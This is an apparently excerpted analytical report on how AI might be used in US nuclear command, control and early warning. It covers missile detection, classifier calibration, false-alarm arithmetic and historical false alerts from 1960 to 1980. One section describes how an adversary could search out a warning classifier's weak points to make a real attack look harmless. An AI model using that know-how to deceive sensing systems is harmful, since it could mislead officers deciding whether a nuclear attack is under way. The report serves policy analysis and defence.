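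The article's main example is Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions. The company reportedly also tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. Stanley McChrystal, a retired general who advises the company, has written that Rhombus predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than the American government did. According to The New Republic, Rhombus's software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate.

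That is a success rate of 78 per cent, but it means little unless we know what the software was predicting. North Korea doesn't launch a missile on most days, so a program that predicted "no launch tomorrow" every day would be right much more than 78 per cent of the time and would never give a warning. Judging the software requires knowing how many launches it predicted, how many it missed and how often it predicted one that didn't happen.

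Better prediction could also calm a crisis. Rhombus officials told *Politico* that during a flare-up between India and Pakistan, their software identified activity at Pakistani bases that others could have mistaken for preparations to use nuclear weapons. No outsider has confirmed this, but similar help could have been useful in 1983, when Soviet officers were reporting exercises as signs of war. But a government that believes a mistaken prediction might bomb a launcher that was never going to fire, and so start a war.

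In an article quoted by The New Republic, John Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, calls the widespread use of AI to find and continuously monitor other states' nuclear forces "especially destabilizing". Tools like these could affect a nuclear crisis without being a formal part of NC3, because intelligence agencies can brief a president on a prediction long before a warning satellite detects anything. The New Republic found no contract that connects Rhombus's software to the launch chain.

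### Drafting options and advising leaders

STRATCOM's leaders have talked most about speed in planning. General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, said in November 2024 that he would rather return with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours if a president asked for something new, according to TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025). He also wanted AI to help with intelligence products and tracking the state of his forces, and he promised that his headquarters would never have a WOPR, the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*.

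Faster drafting would be most useful for a small strike that the prepared plans don't cover. But if software drafted a plan for one in two minutes, the planners and lawyers who check it would become the slowest part of the process, and someone would have to decide whether to give them all the time they need.

In its March 2025 posture statement to the Senate, which Hays quotes, STRATCOM said it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". To do this, it needed data scientists and computing platforms that work at several levels of secrecy. It also repeated the 2022 commitment to keep a human in the loop.

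Correll has kept to this position. In a June 2026 interview for DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026), he described AI as a way to "accelerate decision loops". He and the head of Transportation Command gave detailed examples only from logistics, such as routing aircraft and predicting delays from weather and sea conditions. He was more guarded about nuclear forces, saying that STRATCOM would be "very deliberate" about the technology it used. That August, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*, he listed AI as part of current modernisation work, alongside new missiles, submarines and bombers. In another speech that month, summarised in Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander*, he warned that adversaries could use AI to speed up their targeting and leave commanders less time to decide.

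No public programme puts AI into the president's emergency conference, although the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review lists presidential conferencing among the five essential functions of NC3. Proposals for such help come mostly from analysts. Hays suggests software that models how a crisis might escalate, simulates the adversary's reaction to each American move and points out options that advisers have overlooked. It would resemble a war game running in near real time, drawing on databases and intelligence reports. He also suggests expert systems, which apply a specialist's rules to a narrow task. Software that only displays which submarines and bombers have survived would be easier to check than a simulation of a Russian leader, because reports from the forces can confirm or correct the display.

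### Routing and protecting orders

The same TWZ article covers a 2025 panel where Air Force and Space Force officers discussed AI in NC3. Major General Ty Neuman, then in charge of plans at the command that runs the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, wanted AI to choose the fastest and most secure path for an order from the president to the crews. In a war, some links would be working and others jammed or under enemy control, and he said a human operator wouldn't be able to tell which were safe.

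Neuman also insisted on a human in the loop to make sure that the transmitted data are exactly right, because nobody can trust the output if the input is corrupt. But if the operator can't judge the routes, as Neuman said, they can check only that the message is intact. That may be enough, because a bad route could delay an order or expose it to the enemy but couldn't create a valid one, provided that the routing software has no access to the launch codes.

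Colonel Ryan Rose of the Space Force suggested using AI to predict when NC3 equipment will need maintenance and to spot trends in cyberattacks. Cyber defence is the only nuclear use of AI that Scharre and Depp describe as still making progress. In 2026, STRATCOM invited companies and universities to join a research alliance on NC3, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM Wants Innovation Alliance To Advance NC3 Technologies*. The alliance may produce more proposals of this kind.

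### Other nuclear-armed states

Far less is public about other countries, and much of what follows is inference. Russia says that Perimeter is still on duty, but there is no public evidence that it has added machine learning to the system. McGuire said on ChinaTalk that Russian leaders distrust their own forces. That might explain why they would want to add machine learning, but it isn't evidence that they are doing so.

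China publicly agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step. The agreement concerns the decision to use the weapons, so it does not rule out software that filters warnings or drafts advice, which the United States is developing. China's simpler command network might make such software easier to add, but that is also an inference.

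Britain may acquire some machine processing of warning data without a programme of its own. It hosts one of the five American early-warning radars, and the Space Force unit that operates the warning satellites also supplies warnings to international partners. If Britain is one of them, American filters and fusion software would affect what its government hears about an attack, though Britain would still decide whether to respond.

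India and Pakistan have a stronger motive to speed up assessment than the United States does, because they are neighbours and a missile from one could reach the other within minutes. But the software in the Rhombus example belonged to an American company, so it is not evidence that either country has automated any of its own warning. France, Israel and North Korea have published nothing comparable to the American contracts and requests, so outsiders can't tell whether they have no such projects or keep them secret.

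## How would a machine tell an attack from something else?

A warning system has to determine whether a hot spot in an infrared image is a missile, whether it is aimed at the system's own country, and whether it is a nuclear attack. The sensors measure heat, position and motion, which help a great deal with the first two questions. They can't measure intent, and before a warhead explodes they often can't show whether it is nuclear. A program could therefore recognise missiles almost perfectly and still be unable to recognise a nuclear attack.

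*Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (2026), by David Wright of MIT and Steve Fetter of the University of Maryland, gives a minute-by-minute timetable of American warning. The times below come from that paper, except for the three-minute engine burn, which is an assumption in *Space-based Missile Defense* (2026).

| Question | Main evidence | When it arrives, for a land-based missile | What may stay open |
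|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a missile? | Heat, brightness over time, path of ascent | 1 to 4 minutes after launch | Whether the rocket carries a satellite |
| Is it aimed here? | Speed and direction when the engines stop, then radar | Roughly from 3 minutes, better from 10 | The landing point, if the weapon can manoeuvre |
| Is it a nuclear attack? | Missile type, numbers, targets, intelligence | No fixed time | Intent, and often the kind of warhead |

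Four minutes after launch, the teams at NORAD and STRATCOM have to report their confidence that a nuclear missile threatens North America as "no", "medium" or "high". A machine that took over assessment would have to choose one of these levels itself or produce a number that officers could convert into one.

### Finding the heat

A missile takes up very little of a satellite's image. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (Bouwmans, Zakharova and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 1,000 papers on finding such objects, usually defined as smaller than 9 by 9 pixels. Objects this small have almost no recognisable shape, so a program has to rely mainly on brightness.

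The simplest fixed rule is a threshold for signal strength. *A Computational Framework for Cross-Domain Mission Design and Onboard Cognitive Decision Support* (2026) calculates what a sensor would detect if noise crossed its threshold only once in a million tests. From a satellite about 36,000 km up, an intercontinental missile's plume would be some 780,000 times stronger than the noise, so the sensor would practically always detect it. The sensor would also detect the hot skin of an SR-71, a very fast spy plane, 99.89 per cent of the time, but almost never a civilian jet.

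These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they count only the sensor's own noise. A threshold is very unlikely to miss a large missile, but it can flag many other things, because real images also contain fires and sunlit clouds. If the one-in-a-million rate applied to each pixel, noise alone would cause about one false detection on average in an image of a million pixels.

A better rule compares each pixel with its neighbours, because a distant rocket stands out from its surroundings while warm ground brightens a whole area. But Bouwmans and colleagues report that such filters often strengthen edges too, which causes false alarms in complicated scenes. The rim of a bright cloud is a typical example. GAO notes that the problem is worse from low orbit, because the satellite moves so fast relative to the ground that the background is harder to separate from the target.

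A trained classifier can also use how the light fades around a spot and what kind of background is behind it. About 64 per cent of the methods in the review by Bouwmans and colleagues use deep neural networks, but the review found no algorithm that handles all the main difficulties at once.

Militaries publish few error rates for such software, so the clearest comparison between a neural network and a fixed rule comes from astronomy. *Fireball streak detection with minimal CPU processing requirements* (2019) tested both on 24,457 real images, a month's output from one meteor camera. On the more favourable count, the rule, which looked for straight lines, found about 96 per cent of the events, and the neural network found all of them. But in one group of five nights, the rule gave 278 false positives and the network gave 1,560. The causes included cloud edges and reflections inside the camera.

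The network had fewer misses but far more false alarms. Which method is better for nuclear warning therefore depends partly on how many false alarms its users will accept to avoid a miss.

Classifiers can also confuse one heat source with another for reasons that are obvious afterwards. In *Automating the Wildfire Detection and Scheduling Pipeline with Maneuverable Earth Observation Satellites* (2026), a neural network marked small islands as fires because they were bright against a dark sea. At night it also marked reflective ground in dry regions as fires. The software removed all but the brightest of these false fires by comparing the night images with later passes over the same place.

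### Joining the spots into a track

Missile-warning software also uses repetition, but over seconds instead of days. A fixed rule links a spot in one image to a spot in the next if a missile could have covered the distance in the time between them. If noise has a one-in-100 chance of producing a spot in the right place in any image, and the errors are independent, the chance that it does so five times running is one in ten billion. Errors caused by a sunlit cloud edge are not independent. If the edge looks like a missile in the first image, it may well look like one in the next four, so five detections may be little better evidence than one.

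*A Unified Analysis for Dynamic Programming Track-Before-Detect Algorithms* (2025) studies a method that adds up faint evidence along many possible paths before deciding whether a target is present, instead of judging each image separately. On synthetic data, the method's errors fell roughly exponentially as it used more images. One version did especially well by looking only for objects brighter than their background, so it couldn't find darker ones. The study also used real infrared recordings of drones and birds, with added noise, but these came from a stationary camera, not a satellite.

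A second satellite helps with the errors that repetition can't remove. Sunlight glints off a cloud into a sensor only at certain angles, so a satellite elsewhere in the sky is less likely to record the same glint. Two viewpoints also give a missile's position in three dimensions. The 2011 STRATCOM instruction that Hayes analysed therefore rates the older warning satellites "green" for a region only if two of them cover all of it.

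A good track shows that something is climbing under power, but it could be a space rocket. The United States, China and Russia launched 303 space rockets in 2025, according to Wright and Fetter, more than twice as many as in 2020. Warning crews recognise them by the launch site, the type of rocket, the path of ascent and the air traffic notices issued at least two days ahead. A fixed-rule program can check all four against a list. Unlike the other three, the notice is a statement by the launching country, and a sensor can't confirm what is inside the rocket.

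### Working out the type and the target

Different rockets burn for different lengths of time, and their brightness changes as one stage drops away and the next ignites. A fixed rule compares this brightness curve with a library of known missiles. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Agahi (2026) suggests that AI could make this comparison to help decide whether a warning is credible. A trained classifier would probably help most when cloud hides the first part of the ascent, because it could compare an incomplete curve with many examples.

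Errors at this stage affect later decisions. The STRATCOM instruction uses the term "event mistyping" for reports that put a missile in the wrong category, and Hayes quotes its warning that the assigned type prompts actions at operational and strategic levels.

To predict where a ballistic missile will land, software needs its speed and direction when the engines stop. The missile can change course until then, but afterwards it mostly coasts, and the rest of its path can be calculated from the laws of motion. A trained classifier adds little here, because the equations are already known and the hard part is measuring their inputs.

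Small errors in those inputs matter a great deal. According to Wright and Fetter, a missile needs a speed of about 6.3 km per second to fly 7,500 km and 6.9 km per second to fly 10,000 km, so an extra 100 metres per second adds roughly 400 km on average. Software that overestimated the speed by 1 per cent would put the landing point almost 300 km too far away. It could still tell that the missile was heading for North America, but it might confuse an attack on a missile field with an attack on a city, which could affect the president's choice of response.

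Weapons that manoeuvre need another approach, and machine learning has more to offer here. *Advanced Prediction of Hypersonic Missile Trajectories with CNN-LSTM-GRU Architectures* (2025) describes earlier work that used pieces of a flight path to distinguish types of glide vehicle and ballistic warhead. It also describes a neural network that learned from simulated flights to predict how a glide vehicle skips along the upper atmosphere. A network like this can learn which turns are physically possible and which are common in its training data, but it can't determine which turn the attacker has programmed.

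### What radar adds

Radar sends out its own signal and measures the echo, which gives an object's distance directly, but radar has background problems too.

*Detecting space objects with Earth-observation radar satellites* (2026) shows that a simple threshold can produce many false detections. The researchers searched real radar data for two pieces of space debris without using their known paths. The searches recovered both, but in 2.2 seconds of data they also produced 676 false peaks from ground echoes, all in one of the two searches, though both used the same threshold. The researchers then had to pick out the debris by comparing the candidates with a catalogue and inspecting them by hand. Early-warning radars look up rather than down, so this count doesn't apply to them, but their results with a fixed threshold would also depend on the background.

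Radar engineers deal with this by letting the threshold rise and fall with the surrounding echoes. *Neural Network-Based Multi-Target Detection within Correlated Heavy-Tailed Clutter* (2022) compared two such rules with a neural network on simulated echoes. The researchers set each method's threshold on one batch of data and then changed how "spiky" the background was. Both rules' false-alarm rates drifted from the intended level, and the network's drifted much less. This is good evidence that a trained detector can cope better with changing conditions, at least when the changes are of a kind the simulation covers.

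Saltini and colleagues expect AI to combine evidence from several sensors to tell real warheads from decoys. A detailed radar echo can help to identify an object because it gives a range profile, a graph of how strongly each part of the object reflects along the line of sight. But the profile changes with the angle of view. *Conditional Generative Models for High-Resolution Range Profiles* (2026), a study of ships, points out that many recognition studies use only one profile per target although the signal varies a great deal. A program that used a series of echoes from an object as it turned would have better evidence than one that used a single echo.

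If the radar detects a missile where the satellite track predicted one, the two sensors support each other. If it detects nothing, the first report may have been false, the radar may be broken, or the weapon may be flying below the radar's view. Wright and Fetter analyse a weapon that flies low in this way, entering a low orbit for part of a lap around the Earth and then dropping towards its target. If it flies at an altitude of 120 km, a radar might detect it from only about 1,000 km away, compared with 4,000 to 5,000 km for an ordinary long-range missile. In their timetable, radar confirms such an attack five minutes before the warheads explode, instead of 20.

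Software needs a rule for what to do when satellites report an attack but radar has not detected it. It may dismiss a real attack if it counts the lack of radar detection as contrary evidence, but ignoring the radar gives up the protection of dual phenomenology, which requires two kinds of sensor to detect an attack. Wright and Fetter write that American doctrine allows silo missiles to be launched on warning only after both kinds have done so, although no law stops a president from ordering a launch sooner. A trained program that combined the two kinds of data could unintentionally undermine this requirement. If radar had always agreed with the satellites in its training data, the program might learn to give the radar almost no weight.

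### Is it a nuclear attack?

The STRATCOM instruction defines a "missile threat" as any missile event that could threaten North America, waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, or American forces, interests or allies. The definition, which Hayes reproduces, is based on where a missile might land, so it can include missiles without nuclear warheads and missiles fired by accident.

A missile's type can help identify its warhead, since some missiles carry only nuclear ones. Others can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, so a classifier could identify the missile correctly without determining which kind it carried. Saltini and colleagues describe nuclear and conventional forces as "entangled" because they share missiles, bases and command posts, which makes it hard for an adversary to tell which kind of operation is under way. The problem is even harder in orbit. Wright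 and Fetter write that nobody has yet developed a technical means of detecting whether a satellite carries a nuclear warhead, although there are proposals for one.

The number of missiles and their targets give better evidence of intent. If 200 missiles really are heading for American silos, it is hard to think of an innocent reason. A single missile is much more ambiguous, because the sensor data could be identical whether a government ordered the launch, a crew fired without permission, or a test went wrong. Agahi likewise argues that AI may be good at detecting launches but may lack the understanding of politics and military circumstances needed to judge whether a launch is a genuine threat.

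Designers could add intelligence reports and diplomatic messages to the program's inputs. The program would then be predicting what a government intends, as the KGB's VRYAN tried to do, and its output would be a prediction rather than a measurement even if it were labeled "attack assessment". The most direct sensor evidence comes from the American satellites that detect nuclear explosions, but they can establish that someone has used a nuclear weapon only after it has exploded.

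### Learning from attacks that never happened

Horowitz objects that there has never been a nuclear missile attack for a program to learn from. Engineers can still train and test a program on real data for the first of the three questions and on real flights for much of the second, but for the third they have only simulations and analogies.

Even for the first question, public research relies heavily on partly artificial data. *FeedbackSTS-Det* (2026) describes one of the main satellite collections, with 91,022 images in 200 sequences, as real satellite pictures combined with simulated satellite motion. Successive images in a sequence show nearly the same scene, so for some purposes the collection is closer to 200 examples than to 91,000. Bouwmans and colleagues list the lack of a single large, realistic and balanced dataset as one of the four reasons for slow progress in the field. Military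 datasets may be much better, but outsiders can't check them.

To simulate an attack, someone has to decide how many missiles the enemy fires, from where, and what happens to the sensors during the attack. The classifier learns those assumptions along with the physics. If engineers test it on new attacks from the same simulator, a high score shows that it has learned how the simulator behaves. A simulator built by a separate team would be a harder test, and real test launches could at least check the simulated plumes and flight paths. The Defense Innovation Unit lists the ability to use synthetic data as an advantage for companies bidding to build its new threat-tracking software, and asks for proof of performance on representative test cases.

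A classifier can also mislabel an unfamiliar weapon, because most classifiers choose from a fixed list of types. In 2021 China put an object into orbit that reportedly circled the Earth and released a glide vehicle, which dived towards a target on the ground. A program with only the categories "ballistic missile" and "space launch" would have had to choose one of them. During the ascent, "space launch" might have been the more accurate label, but also the more dangerous one if the object had been a weapon on its way to a target.

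*Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) describes the alternative for radar images, an "open-set" classifier that learns a boundary around the types it knows and labels anything outside it "unknown". The classifier doesn't have to assign every object a known type, but someone still has to decide how tight to make the boundary. If it is too loose, the classifier mistakes new weapons for known types, and if it is too tight, it labels ordinary missiles on unusual paths "unknown" and officers have only minutes to identify them.

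### What a confidence score means

A classifier may label an event a missile with a confidence of 0.9. That score is well calibrated if nine out of ten events that receive it are missiles. Engineers can check this by collecting 1,000 such events and counting the missiles. If there are only 700, they can lower the score to 0.7. They can't check a score for nuclear attack this way, because there are no attacks to count.

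Very high scores are hard to check even for common events. Suppose a program makes no mistakes on 1,000 events that it scored at 0.999. Its true error rate could still be three in 1,000, three times what the score implies, because a program with that error rate has about a 5 per cent chance of making no mistakes on 1,000 events. To confirm a score of 0.999999, engineers would need millions of events.

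Many classifiers also have to divide 100 per cent among the types on their list. When nothing on the list fits, one type may still fit much better than the others and receive 98 per cent. That score reflects only how well the type fits compared with the others, so an officer who reads it as the chance that the type is correct will be far too confident. A calibrated score also does not stay calibrated if conditions change. The radar network described above kept its false-alarm rate fairly steady when the simulated background became spikier, but a nuclear war could disturb sensors in ways that do not appear in any peacetime data.

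Little is public about how the American military would test a machine's ability to tell an attack from something else. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examined STRATCOM's 2020 rules for testing nuclear weapons and the procedures for launching them, and found no measures of an AI system's detection accuracy, false positives or robustness to hostile inputs. This doesn't prove that nobody tests warning software properly, because the rules cover weapons and orders, not warning sensors, and STRATCOM may have revised them.

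### An enemy who wants to fool the software

All the error rates above are for natural events and engineering faults. An enemy might try to make a real attack look harmless, or a harmless event look like an attack, and would search for the cases the software handles worst. A program that is wrong once in 10,000 ordinary events could be wrong nearly every time against someone who had found its weak point.

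An enemy may find a fixed rule easier to guess than a classifier, but engineers can read the rule and see what it would miss. They may not know which features a classifier relies on, and so where it is weak. People can be fooled too, but officers at different posts may notice different things, while copies of one program will all make the same mistake.

The best protection against deception is several kinds of evidence, because the deception has to be consistent across all of them. Wright and Fetter take seriously the possibility that a country could disguise an orbital weapon as a satellite, which might leave only a few minutes' warning. They think such an attack would be extremely risky, and a government would consider it only if it already expected a nuclear strike. Spies or intercepted messages might expose the plan before launch, which no classifier working on sensor data alone could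 do.

### Checking the sensors

Machine learning may be more useful for the more modest task of checking whether a sensor is working. Agahi suggests that AI could look for unusual patterns in the readings that point to a malfunction or unreliable data. The machine would then serve as a backstop, giving officers a reason to doubt a false alarm, and wouldn't have to recognise an attack.

Some checks need only a fixed rule. A satellite's optics spread the light from a distant object over neighbouring pixels, whereas a faulty pixel can be bright alone. One method that Bouwmans and colleagues review uses this difference to reject such faulty pixels. Other rules could catch a reading that never changes, a message that arrives twice or an object that jumps an impossible distance.

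A trained anomaly detector learns what normal operation looks like. It might learn to predict a radar's noise level from its temperature, power supply and recent readings, and flag any reading far from the prediction. The shortage of data is much less of a problem here, because the sensors run day and night and produce years of normal readings. The detector also doesn't need an example of every possible fault.

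Suppose a radar reports 50 missiles. At the same second its noise level jumps, its internal clock slips, and a neighbouring radar that covers part of the same area detects nothing. An anomaly detector could show the duty officer those facts within seconds. It would be less useful if the fault lay in a later part of the warning system. In 1979 the false warning came from a training tape, so every sensor could have passed its health check. To catch an error like that, software would have to trace each missile on the screen back to the sensor that detected it.

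The main danger is that a real attack, like an equipment fault, would be abnormal. A detector trained on years of peacetime data might flag 50 real missiles as a fault because its training data never included so many. Engineers can reduce this risk by having the detector check the equipment's condition, such as voltages and timing, separately from what the equipment reports. They can't eliminate it, because a real attack could also damage sensors and cause a real fault.

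Under the STRATCOM instruction, a regional warning unit that has released a false report must cancel it, and if the system keeps producing errors, the unit can stop reporting until someone fixes the problem. If software could take these steps without human approval, one wrong diagnosis might cut off reports from a working sensor during an attack. A safer design would leave the warning on the screen and show the suspected fault beside it. The officer could then discount the radar warning, but take it seriously again if a satellite detected the same missiles.

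## How often would such a system raise a false alarm?

Even a very accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms, because nuclear attacks are so rare. A leader who hears an alarm can't tell from the system's accuracy alone how likely the alarm is to be real. The leader also needs to know how often attacks happen and how many harmless events the system has to judge.

### Bayes' rule

The comparison uses Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory. It starts from the base rate, which is how common real attacks are among all the events that the system judges:

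odds that an alarm is real = odds before the alarm × (chance of an alarm in an attack ÷ chance of an alarm in a harmless event)

A hypothetical system judges 1,000 events a year, detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm for one harmless event in 100,000. In this example, the chance of an attack in any year is one in 1,000, so the odds that a given event is an attack are about one to a million before any alarm. An alarm is 99,900 times as likely in an attack as in a harmless event, which raises the odds to about one to ten after an alarm. Only about 9 per cent of alarms would therefore be real.

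A second sensor can greatly reduce false alarms, but only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. The table shows the number of alarms over a hypothetical million years, assuming the second sensor also detects 99.9 per cent of attacks.

| Arrangement | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 999 | 10,000 | About 9% |
| Second sensor wrongly confirms 1 false alarm in 1,000 | 998 | 10 | About 99% |
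| Second sensor wrongly confirms 1 false alarm in 10 | 998 | 1,000 | About 50% |

The second row assumes independent errors, which dual phenomenology is supposed to provide. In the third row, an event that causes a false alarm in the first sensor often causes one in the second too, perhaps because one program processes the data from both. The second sensor could be equally accurate on ordinary events in both rows, but the system's false alarm rate depends on how that sensor performs on the few events that have already caused a false alarm in the first.

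The percentages also depend on the base rate, which nobody knows. If a crisis made an attack 100 times more likely, about 91 per cent of the single sensor's alarms would be real. Officers are therefore right to take an alarm more seriously in a crisis, provided they haven't exaggerated the danger. The Soviet leadership may have exaggerated it in the early 1980s. The National Security Archive (2018) published a speech in which Andropov made it the KGB's main objective not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. A program with a fixed peacetime base rate would underestimate the chance that an alarm was real during a crisis. If the program instead adjusted its base rate to intelligence reports, it would repeat any mistakes in them.

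### What the American figures show

The best public count of real events comes from a report by Senators Hart and Goldwater, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). In 1979, American duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences about changes to the sensors or about events that turned out not to be threatening or ambiguous launches. They held another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980, they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 of the more serious kind.

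Of these 3,850 conferences, four led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. None led to a missile attack conference, which includes the president. So about one in 960 reached the middle level, roughly 100 times the false-alarm rate in the invented example. If the chance of an attack was one in 1,000 a year, the chance that a threat assessment conference concerned a real attack was about one in 2,700 before anyone looked at the evidence.

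The absence of any missile attack conference is encouraging, but it can't establish a rate as low as one in 100,000. A system that wrongly reached the top level once in every 1,300 events would still have about a 5 per cent chance of handling 3,850 events without doing so. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one in 100,000 would have taken about 300,000 events without a failure, or 300 years at 1,000 events a year. The record also reflects judgements made by people, so it doesn't show how often a machine that replaced them would be wrong.

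That record also includes only false alarms, because no country has ever attacked the United States with nuclear weapons. An officer who dismissed every alarm would have been right every time. The record therefore shows that people have been good at recognising false alarms, but not how well they would have recognised a real attack.

### When several algorithms must agree

In War on the Rocks, Lowther and McGiffin propose requiring several algorithms to all agree, with a person stepping in if they do not. This safeguard depends on the algorithms making errors independently of one another.

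The proposal doesn't specify how many algorithms the system would use, so this example assumes five. If each detects 99 per cent of real attacks and their errors are independent, all five detect an attack with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95 per cent. In nearly all of the remaining 5 per cent of attacks, the algorithms would disagree and the system would refer the decision to a person. If each algorithm also mistakes 1 per cent of harmless events for an attack, all five would make that mistake on one event in ten billion. At 1,000 events a year, that is one false alarm every ten million years on average.

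The staff who handle disagreements would have a harder job than this suggests, because they could expect to see only false referrals in their whole careers. The algorithms would disagree on about 49 harmless events a year, but on a real attack only about once in 20,000 years. Staff also couldn't use a disagreement to judge whether an event was an attack, because in this example the algorithms are as likely to disagree on an attack as on a harmless event.

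The one-in-ten-billion figure is far too low if the algorithms share a weakness. Engineers might train all five on the same simulated attacks and archive of harmless events. If the archive lacks one unusual kind of cloud reflection, all five could mistake it for a missile, even if they are designed differently. If one event in 10,000 triggers a false alarm from all five, they will unanimously report a false attack about once every ten years, a million times more often than if their errors were independent. Adding more algorithms trained on the same data would hardly help.

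A shared error can also hide a real attack. If none of the five has learned to recognise a new weapon, all five will miss it, and the system will not alert anyone.

Lowther and McGiffin defend redundancy by pointing out that the United States has had about three dozen accidents with nuclear weapons since 1950 without an accidental nuclear explosion. This is good evidence that redundancy can work. But five programs reading the same satellite data provide less redundancy than a satellite and a radar do. Engineers could measure how independent the programs are by running them all on the same events and counting how often they fail together. If two programs each fail once in 100 events, and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in 10,000. If they actually fail together once in 200, the second program adds little protection.

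### The moon over Greenland, 1960

Past false alarms show where errors enter a warning system. A trained classifier, which scores events by how similar they are to labelled examples, can correct only errors in the data it receives.

On 5 October 1960, the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland raised a false alarm, four days after reaching its first operational stage. According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force history, the rising moon triggered alarm level five, the highest at the time, at NORAD's command centre. The radar sent out two fans of pulses, one above the other. The moon entered the upper fan 20 minutes after the lower one, much too slowly for a missile. NORAD's staff received no predictions of where missiles would land, so they treated the alarm as false.

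In 1957, the Air Force asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and the atmosphere. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) points out that no one considered the problem of the moon during the design.

Wright also gives the popular version, in which the radar reported a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Nathan Orlando repeats the figure in the article summarised by RTVI, but Ray doesn't mention it. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that the warning put NORAD on its maximum alert level, but Ray describes only a level of alarm at the command centre, and no alert of nuclear forces. Wright says some accounts describe a calm check and others near panic. The Air Force didn't declare the site ready for automatic operation until the end of January 1961, so engineers were still testing it when the alarm came.

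A classifier would probably have made the same mistake, because the radar had just started work and had not yet recorded moonrises that could be used for training. Once engineers knew the cause, they kept the moon's echoes out of the computer. Later false reports came from vehicles near the antennas and signal generators used for maintenance, then from satellites and their fragments, and each cause needed its own fix. New sensors, including the satellites that the United States now plans for low orbit, are likely to produce false reports with new causes, which a classifier trained on older sensors won't have seen.

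### Test data on live screens, 1979

At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser. Odom wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) that one of three radars on the West Coast had reported "with high confidence" a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The radar had detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit, according to Hart and Goldwater. The alarm reached a threat assessment conference. Odom told Brzezinski that the call had been "chilling" and had made him wonder how to use the last four or five minutes (National Security Archive, *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, 2022). A classifier might have helped if trained on falling debris, but a fixed rule that compared each track with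 a catalogue of orbiting objects would have been easier to check.

A much larger false attack appeared on 9 November. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) passed on defence secretary Harold Brown's written explanation to Carter that a test scenario had got onto NORAD's live displays, which showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way. NORAD's staff couldn't immediately tell that it was false. But officers at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command (SAC) also received data directly from the sensors, and within a minute they saw that the satellites and radars were working normally and detecting no attack.

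According to Brown, a threat assessment conference dismissed the attack in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to give its assessment. In the meantime, ten fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off without the president on board.

Kimball (2019) writes that American bombers and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft were activated and that nobody ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. Brown's account is more credible. He had a reason to reassure the president, but he was writing in a top-secret memo, and a false statement about the bombers would have been easy to expose.

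The cause is also less certain than the usual explanation suggests. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* blames a technician who inserted a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this account a distortion, because software for testing the computers had somehow transferred its simulated attack to the regular display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after a four-month investigation that the exact failure could not be reproduced. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

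Brown told Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. Test data then passed as real twice more within four months, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On 5 March 1980, the computer at a new radar site treated a simulated target as a real one. The next day, an operator at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. Officers recognised both errors immediately because a general was watching each test, and on 6 March all the command posts were also on an open telephone line.

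A classifier that examined the satellite data in November 1979 would have found no missiles. This could have helped officers reject the alarm, but they could already see that the sensors had detected none. A classifier that examined NORAD's processed data could have made things worse, because it would have learned from simulated attacks and the false data also came from one. A more realistic simulation would have led the classifier to report a real attack with higher confidence.

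The several algorithms in Lowther and McGiffin's design would have failed in the same way if they had all received the processed data. The design keeps the radar check, which would have exposed the error only if the radar data had taken a separate route.

### Twos instead of zeros, 1980

On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) records that the possible landing area for one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. A classifier could have correctly identified all four as real missiles and still raised the alarm, because the uncertainty was about where one of them was going.

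The alarms that summer came from a communications device that passed warnings from NORAD's computers to other command posts. To check the links, it constantly sent messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos.

The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Brown to Carter, describes three incidents, including ones on 28 May and 3 June. On 28 May false missile counts appeared for six seconds, and nobody took alert action. On 3 June SAC's screen showed two missiles, then 200, and six minutes after the first display it showed 2,020. Twelve minutes after the first display, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and soon afterwards it showed 220 that had supposedly already landed. NORAD's screens received their data by another route and showed nothing.

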